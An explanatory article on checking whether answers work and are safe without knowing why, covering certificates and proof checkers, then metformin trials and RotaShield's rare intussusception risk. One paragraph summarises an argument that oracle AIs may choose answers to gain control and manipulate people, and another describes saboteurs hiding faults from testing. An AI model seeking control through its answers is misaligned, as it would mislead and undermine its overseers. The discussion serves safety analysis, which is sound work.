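# Verifying That an Answer Works and Is Safe Without Understanding Why It Works

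## What it means to check an answer without understanding it

Verification without understanding means establishing that the answer to a problem works, and that it does no unacceptable harm, when the person who will use it does not know why it works. The answer, or "deliverable", may be a molecule, a proof, a circuit design or a computer program. It comes from an expert, a machine or nature, and the user has to decide whether to rely on it. A deliverable is opaque to a user who does not know its mechanism, meaning the chain of causes or reasons by which it produces its effect. Most people who drive over a bridge could not explain why it stands, but they rely on an engineer who could. The decision is harder when no such explanation is available.

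Sometimes nobody can follow the reasoning behind an answer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had made with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code with no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In other cases somebody understands the reasoning but withholds it because people could misuse it. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies backed the US government's call for a faster move to newer standards, but *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*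 (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. An engineer who replaces a bank's encryption on this advice acts on a conclusion without seeing the reasoning for it.

Both kinds of opacity could arise with an oracle, which *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines as an AI system restricted to answering questions. A sufficiently capable oracle might propose a cure that no biologist can explain, or a design whose derivation would be dangerous to print.

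### Finding and checking

It can cost far more to find an answer than to check it. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest, held around 1960, that allowed five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. The obvious method is to try each prime number up to the square root of 8051, which is about 90. There are 24 such primes, and the first that divides 8051 is the twenty-third, 83. The quicker method is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into a product:

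90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick to factor 8051 and turned to trial division too late to solve the problem. The marker needed only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, to check a student's answer. This showed whether the answer was right, but not how the student had found it. A student who saw the trick, one who divided 23 times and one who copied from a neighbour would all have written the same two numbers.

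The gap grows with the size of the number. In the 1970s a *Scientific American* column gave an estimate of 40 quadrillion years for factoring a 129-digit number. Mathematicians factored it in 1994, and a computer can confirm their answer almost instantly. Pomerance also notes that the estimated running times of the methods he describes are conjectures based on the unproved assumption that certain numbers behave like random ones. People who factor numbers don't need a general proof that a method works, because they can check each factor it produces.

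However, checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and state that the product has exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm the claim, which is much harder than multiplying the primes. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what information comes with the claim.

### The parts of a check

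Suppose a stranger claims that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The specification is the exact statement to be checked, which is that there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, such that *a* × *b* = 8051. If *a* or *b* could be 1, the pair 1 and 8051 would pass, and a similar pair would pass for any prime. The certificate is the data the stranger supplies so that a simple procedure can confirm the claim, in this case the pair 83 and 97. The checker is the person or program that accepts or rejects the certificate, here by confirming that both numbers exceed 1 and that their product is 8051.

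A checker is sound if it rejects false claims, either always or with a stated high probability. It is complete if it accepts true claims that the supplier presents honestly. Checking that a number is composite by multiplying two proposed factors, both greater than 1, is sound and complete. The number 8053 is prime, so no pair of factors will pass, while every composite number has at least one pair that will. A checker that compared only the last digits would still be complete, but it would not be sound. It would accept 3 and 11 as proof that 8053 is composite, because 33 also ends in 3. A checker that refused any factor above 90 would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject 83 and 97, the only pair that proves 8051 is composite.

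Computer scientists have built this arrangement into software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that produce a certificate with every output, and stresses that the user need not understand how the program found either one. The user does need to understand why the certificate proves the output correct.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a check to be reliable. For 8051, it includes the rules of multiplication, the checker's arithmetic and the checker's own copy of the number. The last is easy to overlook, but McConnell and colleagues warn that a program could alter its input, leaving the user to check a correct answer to a different question. The method is attractive because the user doesn't have to trust the stranger who supplied the factors.

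The user must still trust the checker. The traditional justification was that checkers are simple enough to get right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) goes further by giving a mathematical proof that a given checker accepts all valid certificates (completeness) and only valid ones (soundness). This reduces how much the user has to trust but doesn't eliminate it, since the user must now trust the software that checked the proof.

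In practice, the specification may be a weaker point than the proof checker. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, considers it far likelier that people will prove the wrong thing than that well-established proof-checking software will fail. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that receives 9, 4, 7 and returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. McConnell and colleagues point out that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Cook describes a more serious case from work on Amazon's drone program, where collision-avoidance software had a formal proof of correctness. The proof was valid, but it assumed that two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft do not do.

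### Three kinds of claim

How much a check can prove depends heavily on the kind of claim. An existence claim has the form "there is an *x* that does this", and one example proves it. Existence claims include "8051 has a factor between 1 and itself" and "some key opens this lock".

No single case can settle an average claim, such as "this treatment helps on average", because some patients recover without treatment and others stay ill with it, but a sample can estimate the average benefit. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who take a headache pill feel better within an hour, compared with 40 of 100 who take a dummy pill. The estimated benefit is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 34. We can calculate this without knowing what the pill does inside the body.

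One bad case refutes a universal claim such as "it never does harm", but good cases prove it only if they cover every possibility. Some universal claims still have short certificates. Suppose a host wants to seat 40 guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If three of the guests have all quarrelled with one another, naming those three proves that no seating works, because two of them must share a table. The host does not have to check the more than a trillion ways to divide the guests. McConnell and colleagues use the general form of this example, in which the certificate is a closed chain of quarrels with an odd number of links. A theorem guarantees that such a chain exists whenever the seating is impossible. The host does not need to know the theorem, only why a chain rules out every seating.

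This works because the specification defines in advance both the possible seatings and what counts as failure. Nobody can define in advance everything a new drug might do to everyone who might take it. A claim that the drug is safe covers patients with other illnesses, combinations with other medicines, decades of use, and kinds of injury that nobody has thought to look for. The guideline on trial statistics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 1998 states that the range of possible adverse effects is very large and that unforeseeable ones are always possible, so conclusive safety information from confirmatory trials is "the exception rather than the rule".

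Efficacy means that the deliverable does what the user asked, and a claim of efficacy is usually an existence claim or a claim about an average. Safety means that the deliverable does no unacceptable harm, including harm that nobody thought to ask about, so a claim of safety is usually universal. There are exceptions. A bridge has to do more than hold on average to count as working, and the rate of a known side effect is an average that a trial can estimate. But the difference explains why the same evidence can leave a user confident that something works and much less confident that it is safe.

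### Three routes to a verdict

One way to check an answer is to test it empirically, by using or running it and recording what happens. In medicine, the standard test is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and compares outcomes. Such evidence can support the use of a drug like metformin, a diabetes medicine that doctors knew worked before anyone knew how. Testing needs no certificate from the supplier, but a trial covers only the people who took part and the period during which researchers followed them. A trial of ordinary size may show no case of a rare harm, and it cannot show a harm that appears only after the trial ends. Software testers can likewise find errors but cannot show that none remain, and without certificates they can test only on inputs whose correct answers they already know.

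Machine-checkable certificates replace sampling with proof. The user relies only on the checker, so the supplier can run its program on an untrusted remote computer and keep the code secret. In mathematics the checker is often a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed Alpöge's proof one day after its release, long before anyone could claim to understand it. This method requires an exact specification and a certificate short enough to check. No one knows how to write either for the claim that a molecule will not harm anyone.

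Interactive proofs replace the fixed certificate with a series of questions and answers. The verifier, who tests the claim, puts unpredictable questions to the prover, who makes the claim and may be far more powerful. Soundness is probabilistic. If every round catches a false claim at least half the time, whatever the prover answers, then a false claim will survive twenty independent rounds less than once in a million attempts. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else, which makes it suitable for reasoning that is too dangerous to publish. Google has used one to vouch for a code-breaking circuit without disclosing the circuit. These methods also have a trusted base, which includes the verifier's own program, and Firsov and Livshits argue in *The Ouroboros of ZK* that this program needs formal verification. Like a certificate, an interactive proof establishes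 only the claim in the specification.

### Flaws by accident and flaws by design

Everything so far applies to a supplier who makes honest mistakes. A supplier who wants the user to miss a flaw is a different problem, and it affects the three routes unequally. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, contrasts "Murphy's" computer, which goes wrong by bad luck, with "Satan's", which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which computers identify one another over a network that an enemy may control. Even at that length, one protocol contained a serious error that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another contained one that lasted seventeen. The designers, who included Needham, were honest, and there is little reason to expect quicker discovery when the author has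 hidden the error on purpose.

Testing is least reliable when someone has hidden a fault deliberately. An accidental fault that affects one input in a thousand will almost certainly show up in a hundred thousand random tests. But a saboteur can write a program that misbehaves only on one secret input out of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit values, and a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it. Similarly, a medical trial measures how often harm occurred under the trial's conditions, so it provides little evidence about a harm that someone designed to appear under other conditions.

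A sound checker rejects wrong answers whether they are accidental or deliberate. McConnell and colleagues note that if someone tampers with a certifying program, the checker either rejects the result or accepts one that is correct anyway, in which case the user has lost nothing. This protection covers only what is in the specification. A program may sort a list correctly, supply a valid certificate for the result and also send a copy of the list to a stranger.

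Armstrong and O'Rourke raise the same difficulty for oracles. They argue that even if an oracle can affect the world only through its answers, most oracles would have a motive to choose answers that give them more control. They assume that such systems will be extremely capable and that people will be very easy to manipulate, without claiming to know either, reasoning that a method that is safe against a hostile oracle should also be safe against a harmless one.

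## Metformin: a drug shown to work before anyone knew how

Metformin is an easier case than a hostile oracle because nobody designed it to deceive its users. Doctors first gave it to people with type 2 diabetes in 1957, according to *Repurposing Metformin for Vascular Disease*. In this disease the body responds poorly to insulin, so glucose builds up in the blood and, over the years, damages the heart, eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. Metformin lowers blood glucose, and *Impact of metformin on cardiovascular disease* (Griffin, Leaver and Irving, 2017) describes it as the world's most-prescribed oral drug for that purpose. In 2026 biologists were still arguing about how it lowers glucose.

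The best-known evidence that metformin benefits patients in the long term comes from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), which began enrolling patients in 1977 and published its metformin results in 1998. The main metformin comparison involved 753 overweight people (average age 53) with newly diagnosed diabetes whose blood glucose was still high after three months of dieting. Researchers randomly assigned 342 to metformin and 411 to conventional treatment, mainly diet, and followed them for a median of 10.7 years. They counted deaths and complications such as heart attacks, strokes, kidney failure and amputations.

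### How a trial works without a theory of the drug

Metformin's benefit was visible only against a comparison group. Doctors track diabetes by glycated haemoglobin, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months. In the metformin group it averaged 7.3 per cent at the start, according to Wiki Journal Club's *UKPDS 34*, and the median during the trial was 7.4 per cent. From those figures alone, the drug would seem to have done nothing, but type 2 diabetes usually gets worse with time, and the median in the diet group was 8.0 per cent.

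The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes without the drug. If doctors had chosen who received metformin, they would have avoided giving it to people with failing kidneys, who are more likely to die whatever they take. The metformin group would then have lived longer even if the drug did nothing. Researchers can adjust for kidney disease if they know about it, but not for a cause of death that nobody has discovered.

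Random assignment deals with both kinds of cause. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it, and researchers see only one of them. The average benefit is the average difference between Y₁ and Y₀ over all the patients, so nobody can observe it directly. But if chance alone decides who gets the drug, the treated patients' outcomes are a random sample of the Y₁ values and the untreated patients' outcomes are a random sample of the Y₀ values. The difference between the two group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the average benefit. Because the assignment is unrelated to a patient's genes, income or undiagnosed illnesses, the argument covers even causes that no one has thought of. It also doesn't depend on what the drug does inside the body.

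The resulting balance is approximate, but statisticians can calculate how far off it is likely to be. Suppose that 30 per cent of the patients carried an unknown gene that shortens life. With groups of 342 and 411, the proportion of carriers in the two groups would differ by less than about 7 percentage points in 95 trials out of 100. With 20 patients in each group, that figure would be 28 points.

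To keep this balance, researchers must count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they later receive. In the diet group, 44 per cent went on to need glucose-lowering drugs. Excluding those patients would have left the diet group with the mildest cases.

Assigning patients by chance makes the groups alike at the start, but people can still treat them differently afterwards. Trials usually guard against this with blinding, in which the comparison group takes a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one, and neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. UKPDS had no placebo group for metformin. *Reappraisal of Metformin Efficacy in the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* (Boussageon, Supper and colleagues, 2012) points out that this could exaggerate the benefit, for example if one group received more statins or blood-pressure drugs, and that the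 investigators never published those details. *10-Year Follow-up of Intensive Glucose Control in Type 2 Diabetes* (Holman, Paul and colleagues, 2008) reports that the committee that classified the outcomes did not know which treatment each patient had been given. This prevents biased judgements about what counts as a heart attack, but it does not prevent unequal care.

Researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they see any results. If they compare a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. According to Boussageon and colleagues, the UKPDS investigators changed both the primary outcome and the length of the study partway through, after learning of unfavourable results.

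### What the trial found

Compared with the diet group, the metformin group had a 32 per cent lower risk of any diabetes-related complication or death (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47). The risk of a diabetes-related death was 42 per cent lower (9 to 63), and the risk of death from any cause was 36 per cent lower (9 to 55). If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Both intervals for death exclude zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, but they include both modest and very large benefits.

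A relative reduction says little to a patient who does not know the starting risk. Holman and colleagues give the number of deaths by the end of the trial, which makes it possible to work out the number needed to treat, meaning how many people must take the drug for one of them to benefit:

Risk of death with diet: 89 ÷ 411 = 21.7%

Risk of death with metformin: 50 ÷ 342 = 14.6%

Difference: 7.0 percentage points

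Number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.070 ≈ 14

For every 14 such patients who started on metformin instead of diet, there was about one fewer death during the trial. The confidence interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 12.5 percentage points, so the true number of patients treated per death avoided could be anywhere from 8 to 64. These proportions imply a relative reduction of about 32 per cent, which differs slightly from the published 36 per cent because the published figure accounts for when people died.

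A trial can also miss a benefit that exists. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. If metformin lowered the risk of death by 7 percentage points, a trial of this size would have had about a 70 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. If the benefit were half as large, the chance would have been less than one in four, and researchers would have needed about 2,700 patients in each group to raise it to 90 per cent. As Holman and colleagues suggest, low power is probably why the 29 per cent reduction in damage to small blood vessels was not statistically significant.

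### The sub-trial that pointed the other way

In a second randomized test of metformin within UKPDS, there were more deaths among patients given the drug. The test involved 537 patients whose glucose remained high despite the maximum dose of a sulfonylurea, an older type of drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin. Metformin was added for 268 of them, and the other 269 continued as before. Over about six and a half years, 26 of the patients who added metformin died of diabetes-related causes, compared with 14 of the others. The increase in risk was 96 per cent, with an interval of 2 to 275. For deaths from any cause, Boussageon and colleagues give an increase of 60 per cent (2 to 152).

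The investigators attributed this to chance, and they may have been right. The lower end of each interval is close to zero, and an analysis of 4,416 UKPDS patients found no excess of diabetes-related deaths among those who took both drugs, although they had not been randomly assigned to the combination. Boussageon and colleagues object that both comparisons were randomized and provide the same level of evidence, yet later writers have often cited only the favourable one. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* makes the same complaint. The complaint is fair, because anyone who dismisses the second result as chance needs a reason not to dismiss the first. Knowing how metformin prevents deaths might help researchers predict whether a sulfonylurea would interfere with it, but without that knowledge they need more trials to settle the question.

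The sub-trial also shows why the choice of outcome matters. Adding metformin lowered median glycated haemoglobin to 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent without it, but more of the patients who received it died. Holman and colleagues note that metformin had a smaller effect on glucose than sulfonylureas or insulin did in a larger group of patients, but only metformin significantly reduced deaths during the trial. Researchers need a theory of how the drug prevents death to infer from lower glucose that patients will live longer, but they can count deaths without one.

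### Longer follow-up and other trials

The trial ended in 1997 and the patients returned to ordinary care. Within a year the groups no longer differed in glycated haemoglobin. Holman and colleagues followed the patients for ten more years, and *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) extended the follow-up to 24 years using health service records. The table gives the reduction in risk, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for patients originally assigned to metformin compared with those assigned to diet.

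| Follow-up to | Death from any cause | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| End of trial, 1997 | 36% (9 to 55) | 39% (11 to 59) |
| 10 years later, 2007 | 27% (11 to 41) | 33% (11 to 49) |
| 24 years later, 2021 | 20% (5 to 32) | 31% (12 to 46) |

The 2024 analysis concludes that the benefit shows no sign of waning. The estimated reduction in deaths has fallen at each stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the decline may mean little. By 2021 the absolute reduction in deaths was 4.9 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 20 patients. Holman and colleagues call the lasting benefit of early treatment a "legacy effect" and say its mechanism is unclear.

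Longer follow-up of the same patients reduces the role of chance but cannot correct for the missing placebo. Other trials offer a more independent test and have not confirmed the effect on survival. Boussageon and colleagues pooled trials with 13,110 patients and found that the risk of death with metformin was 0.99 times the risk without it (0.75 to 1.31), a range compatible with substantial benefit or substantial harm. Griffin and colleagues included only trials that isolated the effect of metformin and found a ratio of 0.96 (0.84 to 1.09). Many of the trials were short, few patients died in them, and UKPDS supplied most of the data in the second analysis. Griffin and colleagues think a definitive placebo-controlled trial in people with diabetes is now unlikely.

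The evidence that metformin lowers glucose is much stronger, and this effect is well established. *Efficacy of Metformin in Patients with Non-Insulin-Dependent Diabetes Mellitus* (DeFronzo and Goodman, 1995) reports a double-blind trial in which 143 obese patients received metformin and 146 received a placebo. After 29 weeks, average glycated haemoglobin was 7.1 per cent with metformin and 8.6 per cent with the placebo. The claim that metformin prolongs life is plausible for overweight people with newly diagnosed diabetes, but it depends heavily on one unblinded trial.

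### The search for the mechanism

Scientists have changed their minds several times about how metformin lowers glucose. Navdeep Chandel, a biochemist, joked to Live Science, for *The popular diabetes drug metformin has been used for decades*, that every year brings "a new mechanism for metformin that says last year's mechanism was wrong". *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), a study Chandel worked on, recounts that before the 1990s researchers thought the drug mainly helped tissues, including the gut, to use glucose. Better measurements then drew attention to the liver, which makes glucose and seemed to make less of it under metformin. One proposal was that the drug blocks complex I, a large assembly of proteins that helps mitochondria produce energy for the cell. The objection was that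 this takes a far higher concentration of metformin than the liver ever receives.

Sebo and colleagues argue that metformin works by blocking complex I in the gut, and that earlier researchers had the right target but the wrong organ. The drug can be up to 300 times as concentrated in the gut as in the blood, which is enough to block complex I there. When gut cells cannot use their mitochondria normally, they switch to a process that burns much more glucose for the same energy and releases lactate. To test this explanation, the team bred mice whose gut cells made a yeast enzyme that does much of complex I's work and is resistant to metformin. The drug increased the gut's uptake of glucose and the level of lactate in the blood in ordinary mice, but not in the modified mice. Chandel told Live Science that the modification removed about 80 per cent of the drug's effect on blood sugar.

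Some evidence in people supports this. The blood level of citrulline, which comes from mitochondria in the small intestine, fell in 33 volunteers after they took metformin. Metformin also makes the gut show up brightly on scans of glucose uptake, which can hide tumours. Doctors who use these scans to look for cancer had learned to stop the drug beforehand, even though no one could yet explain the effect.

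How metformin works is still not settled. The decisive experiments used male mice, as Manuel Vázquez Carrera, an outside pharmacologist, pointed out to Live Science. *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology* supports a different account, in which low concentrations of the drug bind a protein called PEN2 and switch on AMPK, an enzyme that regulates how cells use energy, without disturbing the mitochondria. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers uncover a new player mediating metformin's anti-diabetic action* describes a pathway in the brain. More than one account may be partly right, since metformin acts on several organs. All of them mainly address how the drug lowers glucose, and even a complete answer to that would not settle why patients in UKPDS lived longer.

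### Phenformin and the value of knowing a drug's relatives

Metformin belongs to a family of drugs called biguanides, and an earlier member, phenformin, turned out to be dangerous. It lowered glucose, but in some patients it caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactate that makes the blood acidic and is often fatal. In a double-blind trial, the University Group Diabetes Program, more patients also died of cardiovascular causes on phenformin than on a placebo. Boussageon and colleagues say these cardiovascular deaths ended the drug's use, while Sebo and colleagues cite lactic acidosis, which was the basis for the US government's emergency order against phenformin in 1977.

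Phenformin is similar to metformin but has a longer side chain, so it dissolves more easily in fat and binds more strongly to mitochondrial membranes. Boussageon and colleagues think this may explain why metformin is less likely to cause lactic acidosis. Sebo and colleagues found that phenformin lowers glucose in mice through the same block in the gut, and that this block also raises lactate. If the same is true in people, the benefit and the danger come from the same mechanism. A chemist who knew this in the 1950s could have warned doctors to watch for lactic acidosis before the first patient took either drug.

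Regulators in the 1990s were suspicious of metformin simply because it was chemically related to phenformin. It reached the US market in 1995, after decades of use elsewhere. The FDA had approved it in December 1994 on evidence that it lowered glucose, more than three years before the UKPDS results on deaths. Because of phenformin's history, metformin's label carried a prominent warning about lactic acidosis and an instruction not to prescribe it to people with kidney disease, since the kidneys clear it from the body. The reported rate on the label was about 0.03 cases per 1,000 patients a year, roughly half of them fatal. A later safety trial, COSMIC, gave metformin to 7,227 people for a year and recorded no cases, although fewer than one would have been expected at that rate.

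### What the law asks for

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Since 1997, the FDA has been allowed to accept one such investigation together with confirmatory evidence. Its regulations define well-controlled investigations by criteria close to the steps above, including a valid comparison, a method of assignment that minimizes bias, precautions against biased observation, and a well-defined outcome. The law does not require the manufacturer to explain how the drug works. If nobody knows, the manufacturer only has to acknowledge that on the label. A manufacturer also cannot substitute a convincing mechanism for evidence of benefit, which is prudent because trials have overturned some very convincing mechanisms.

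Drugs with no known mechanism are less common than metformin's history might suggest. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) starts from an estimate that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which the drug mainly acts) and that up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. The team used software to predict the missing targets from each drug's chemical similarity to others. Most of the predictions were already in the published literature but missing from the standard databases, and only 13 FDA-approved drugs still had no known target. However, a target is only the first step in a mechanism. Researchers proposed complex I as metformin's target long before the 2026 experiments in the gut, and they are still debating the steps that follow.

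A molecule designed by AI has to pass the same kind of trial. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The primary outcome was safety, and the proportion of patients with at least one adverse event was similar in all four groups. Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186), while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres (from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76). Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the result justifies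 a larger trial but does not establish that the drug works.

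## RotaShield: a rare harm that the trials were too small to show

A trial of 71 patients, like the one for rentosertib, will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Much larger trials can miss it too, as RotaShield's did. RotaShield was the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, the virus sent about 50,000 American children to hospital and killed 20 to 40, and it killed an estimated 600,000 children worldwide. Infants swallowed the live-virus vaccine at two, four and six months of age. In trials it prevented at least half of all cases of rotavirus diarrhoea and nearly all the hospital admissions. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October 1999 because of intussusception.

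In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next like a section of a telescope. The trapped part can lose its blood supply and die. If doctors catch it within a day, they can usually push the bowel back with an enema of air or liquid, but some infants need surgery. Intussusception also happens without any vaccine, in about 50 cases per 100,000 American infants a year.

### What the trials found

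Before licensing, researchers had given RotaShield or closely related vaccines to 10,054 infants and a placebo to 4,633. Five of the vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one in the placebo group:

Vaccine: 5 ÷ 10,054 = 5.0 per 10,000

Placebo: 1 ÷ 4,633 = 2.2 per 10,000

Six cases are too few to show that the vaccine raised the risk, even though the risk looks more than twice as high with it. Vaccinated infants made up 68 per cent of the infants in the trials, so if the vaccine had no effect, each case had a 68 per cent chance of being in the vaccinated group. At least five of the six cases would then be in that group 39 per cent of the time.

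In its March 1999 recommendations, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, pointed out that only two of the five infants had received RotaShield itself and judged that the link "appears to be temporal rather than causal". But three of the five had fallen ill within about a week of a dose, which was a reason for suspicion. Wyeth listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible adverse reaction, and CDC's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance after release. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a later review, notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk.

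### The rule of three

Suppose that a vaccine harms each infant with probability *p*, and that the harm never occurs otherwise. An infant escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* infants in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, researchers need a trial large enough to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

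*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The same equation also bounds the risk after a trial that finds no cases. If *p* were greater than 3/*n*, a trial of *n* people would find at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Number vaccinated | Chance of seeing a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound on the risk if no case appears |
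|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) says that trials of a new vaccine usually include about 5,000 to 10,000 subjects. Even if all of them received the vaccine, the chance of seeing at least one case of such a harm would be between 39 and 63 per cent.

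### Harms that also occur naturally

The rule of three assumes that one case is enough to incriminate the vaccine. With intussusception it is not, because some infants would have had it anyway, and researchers have to show that there are more cases than there should be. If *r*₁ is the risk without the vaccine and *r*₂ the risk with it, the number of infants needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₂ − *r*₁)²

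The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Suppose researchers count cases for 102 days, which covers at least a month after each of three doses. Without the vaccine, about 1.4 infants in 10,000 will have intussusception in that time. If the vaccine causes one more case per 10,000, the risk rises to 2.4 in 10,000, and the formula gives about 300,000 infants in each group.

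A rare harm is far harder to detect when the condition is already common. If 5 per cent of infants have an ear infection during the trial, and a vaccine causes one in an extra infant per 10,000, the rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.01 per cent. A trial would need nearly 80 million infants in each group to detect that increase.

A trial can be smaller if researchers know when the harm occurs. If all the extra cases of intussusception come in the week after the first dose, they can ignore the rest of the 102 days. Only about 0.1 infants in 10,000 would have a natural case during that week, so the trial would need about 94,000 infants in each group. But researchers can choose that week in advance only if someone has already found that the extra cases occur then.

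### How the reporting system raised the alarm

CDC and the FDA run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which doctors, manufacturers and parents can report any illness that follows a vaccination. Between December 1998 and early June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, compares this with four reports for all other vaccines over the previous eight years. By early July, the number of reports after RotaShield had risen to 15. Of those 15 infants, 13 had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

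The number of reports alone did not show a problem. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, used Wyeth's estimate that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June. With that many doses, 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance in the week after a dose, and VAERS had received only 11 reports of such cases. However, doctors do not report every case. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) describes a later study that found that 47 per cent of cases were reported. It also gives a lower estimate of about 1 million doses, which would reduce the expected number of cases to about ten.

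The clustering in the first week was more suggestive, although doctors are also more likely to report an illness that begins three days after vaccination than one that begins two months after. CDC therefore needed data that did not depend on anyone's decision to report. The health care organization Kaiser Permanente had hospital records for vaccinated and unvaccinated infants in northern California. Their rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both post-vaccination rates were imprecise because the first came from a single infant and the second from three. After adjustment for age, the Kaiser data gave a relative risk of 5.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 50.

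On 16 July 1999, CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November, while acknowledging that none of the evidence was conclusive. Waiting carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then.

### How large the risk was

Two larger studies established that the vaccine caused intussusception. In 19 states, CDC compared recent RotaShield vaccination among 429 infants who had had intussusception and 1,763 similar infants who had not. The risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose as in unvaccinated infants (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 110). A study of 463,277 children in managed care organizations found a thirtyfold increase over the same days (9 to 105). Neither study assigned the vaccine at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it is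 hard to think of a difference that would raise the risk so much for five days and then disappear.

A thirtyfold increase over five days adds few cases, because so few infants would have a case in any given five days without the vaccine. The two studies implied one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Other researchers, who compared hospital admissions before and after the vaccine's introduction, found a much smaller increase. One analysis estimated one extra admission per 66,000 to 302,000 infants. A second used a lower estimate of how many infants had been vaccinated and found one per 13,500 to 31,500. These researchers suggested that RotaShield mostly brought forward cases that would have happened within months anyway.

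The expert panel that reviewed the studies in 2001 found the trigger theory intriguing but unproven, and estimated the risk at about one in 10,000, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. Peter and Myers report that fewer than 13 per cent of infants had received the vaccine, so a risk of one in 10,000 would have raised the national total by less than 3 per cent, which is hard to detect in figures that fluctuate from year to year. Follow-up of the managed care group also counted against the theory. If the vaccine had only brought cases forward, vaccinated infants should have had fewer than usual later on, but after three weeks their risk was about the same as that of unvaccinated infants.

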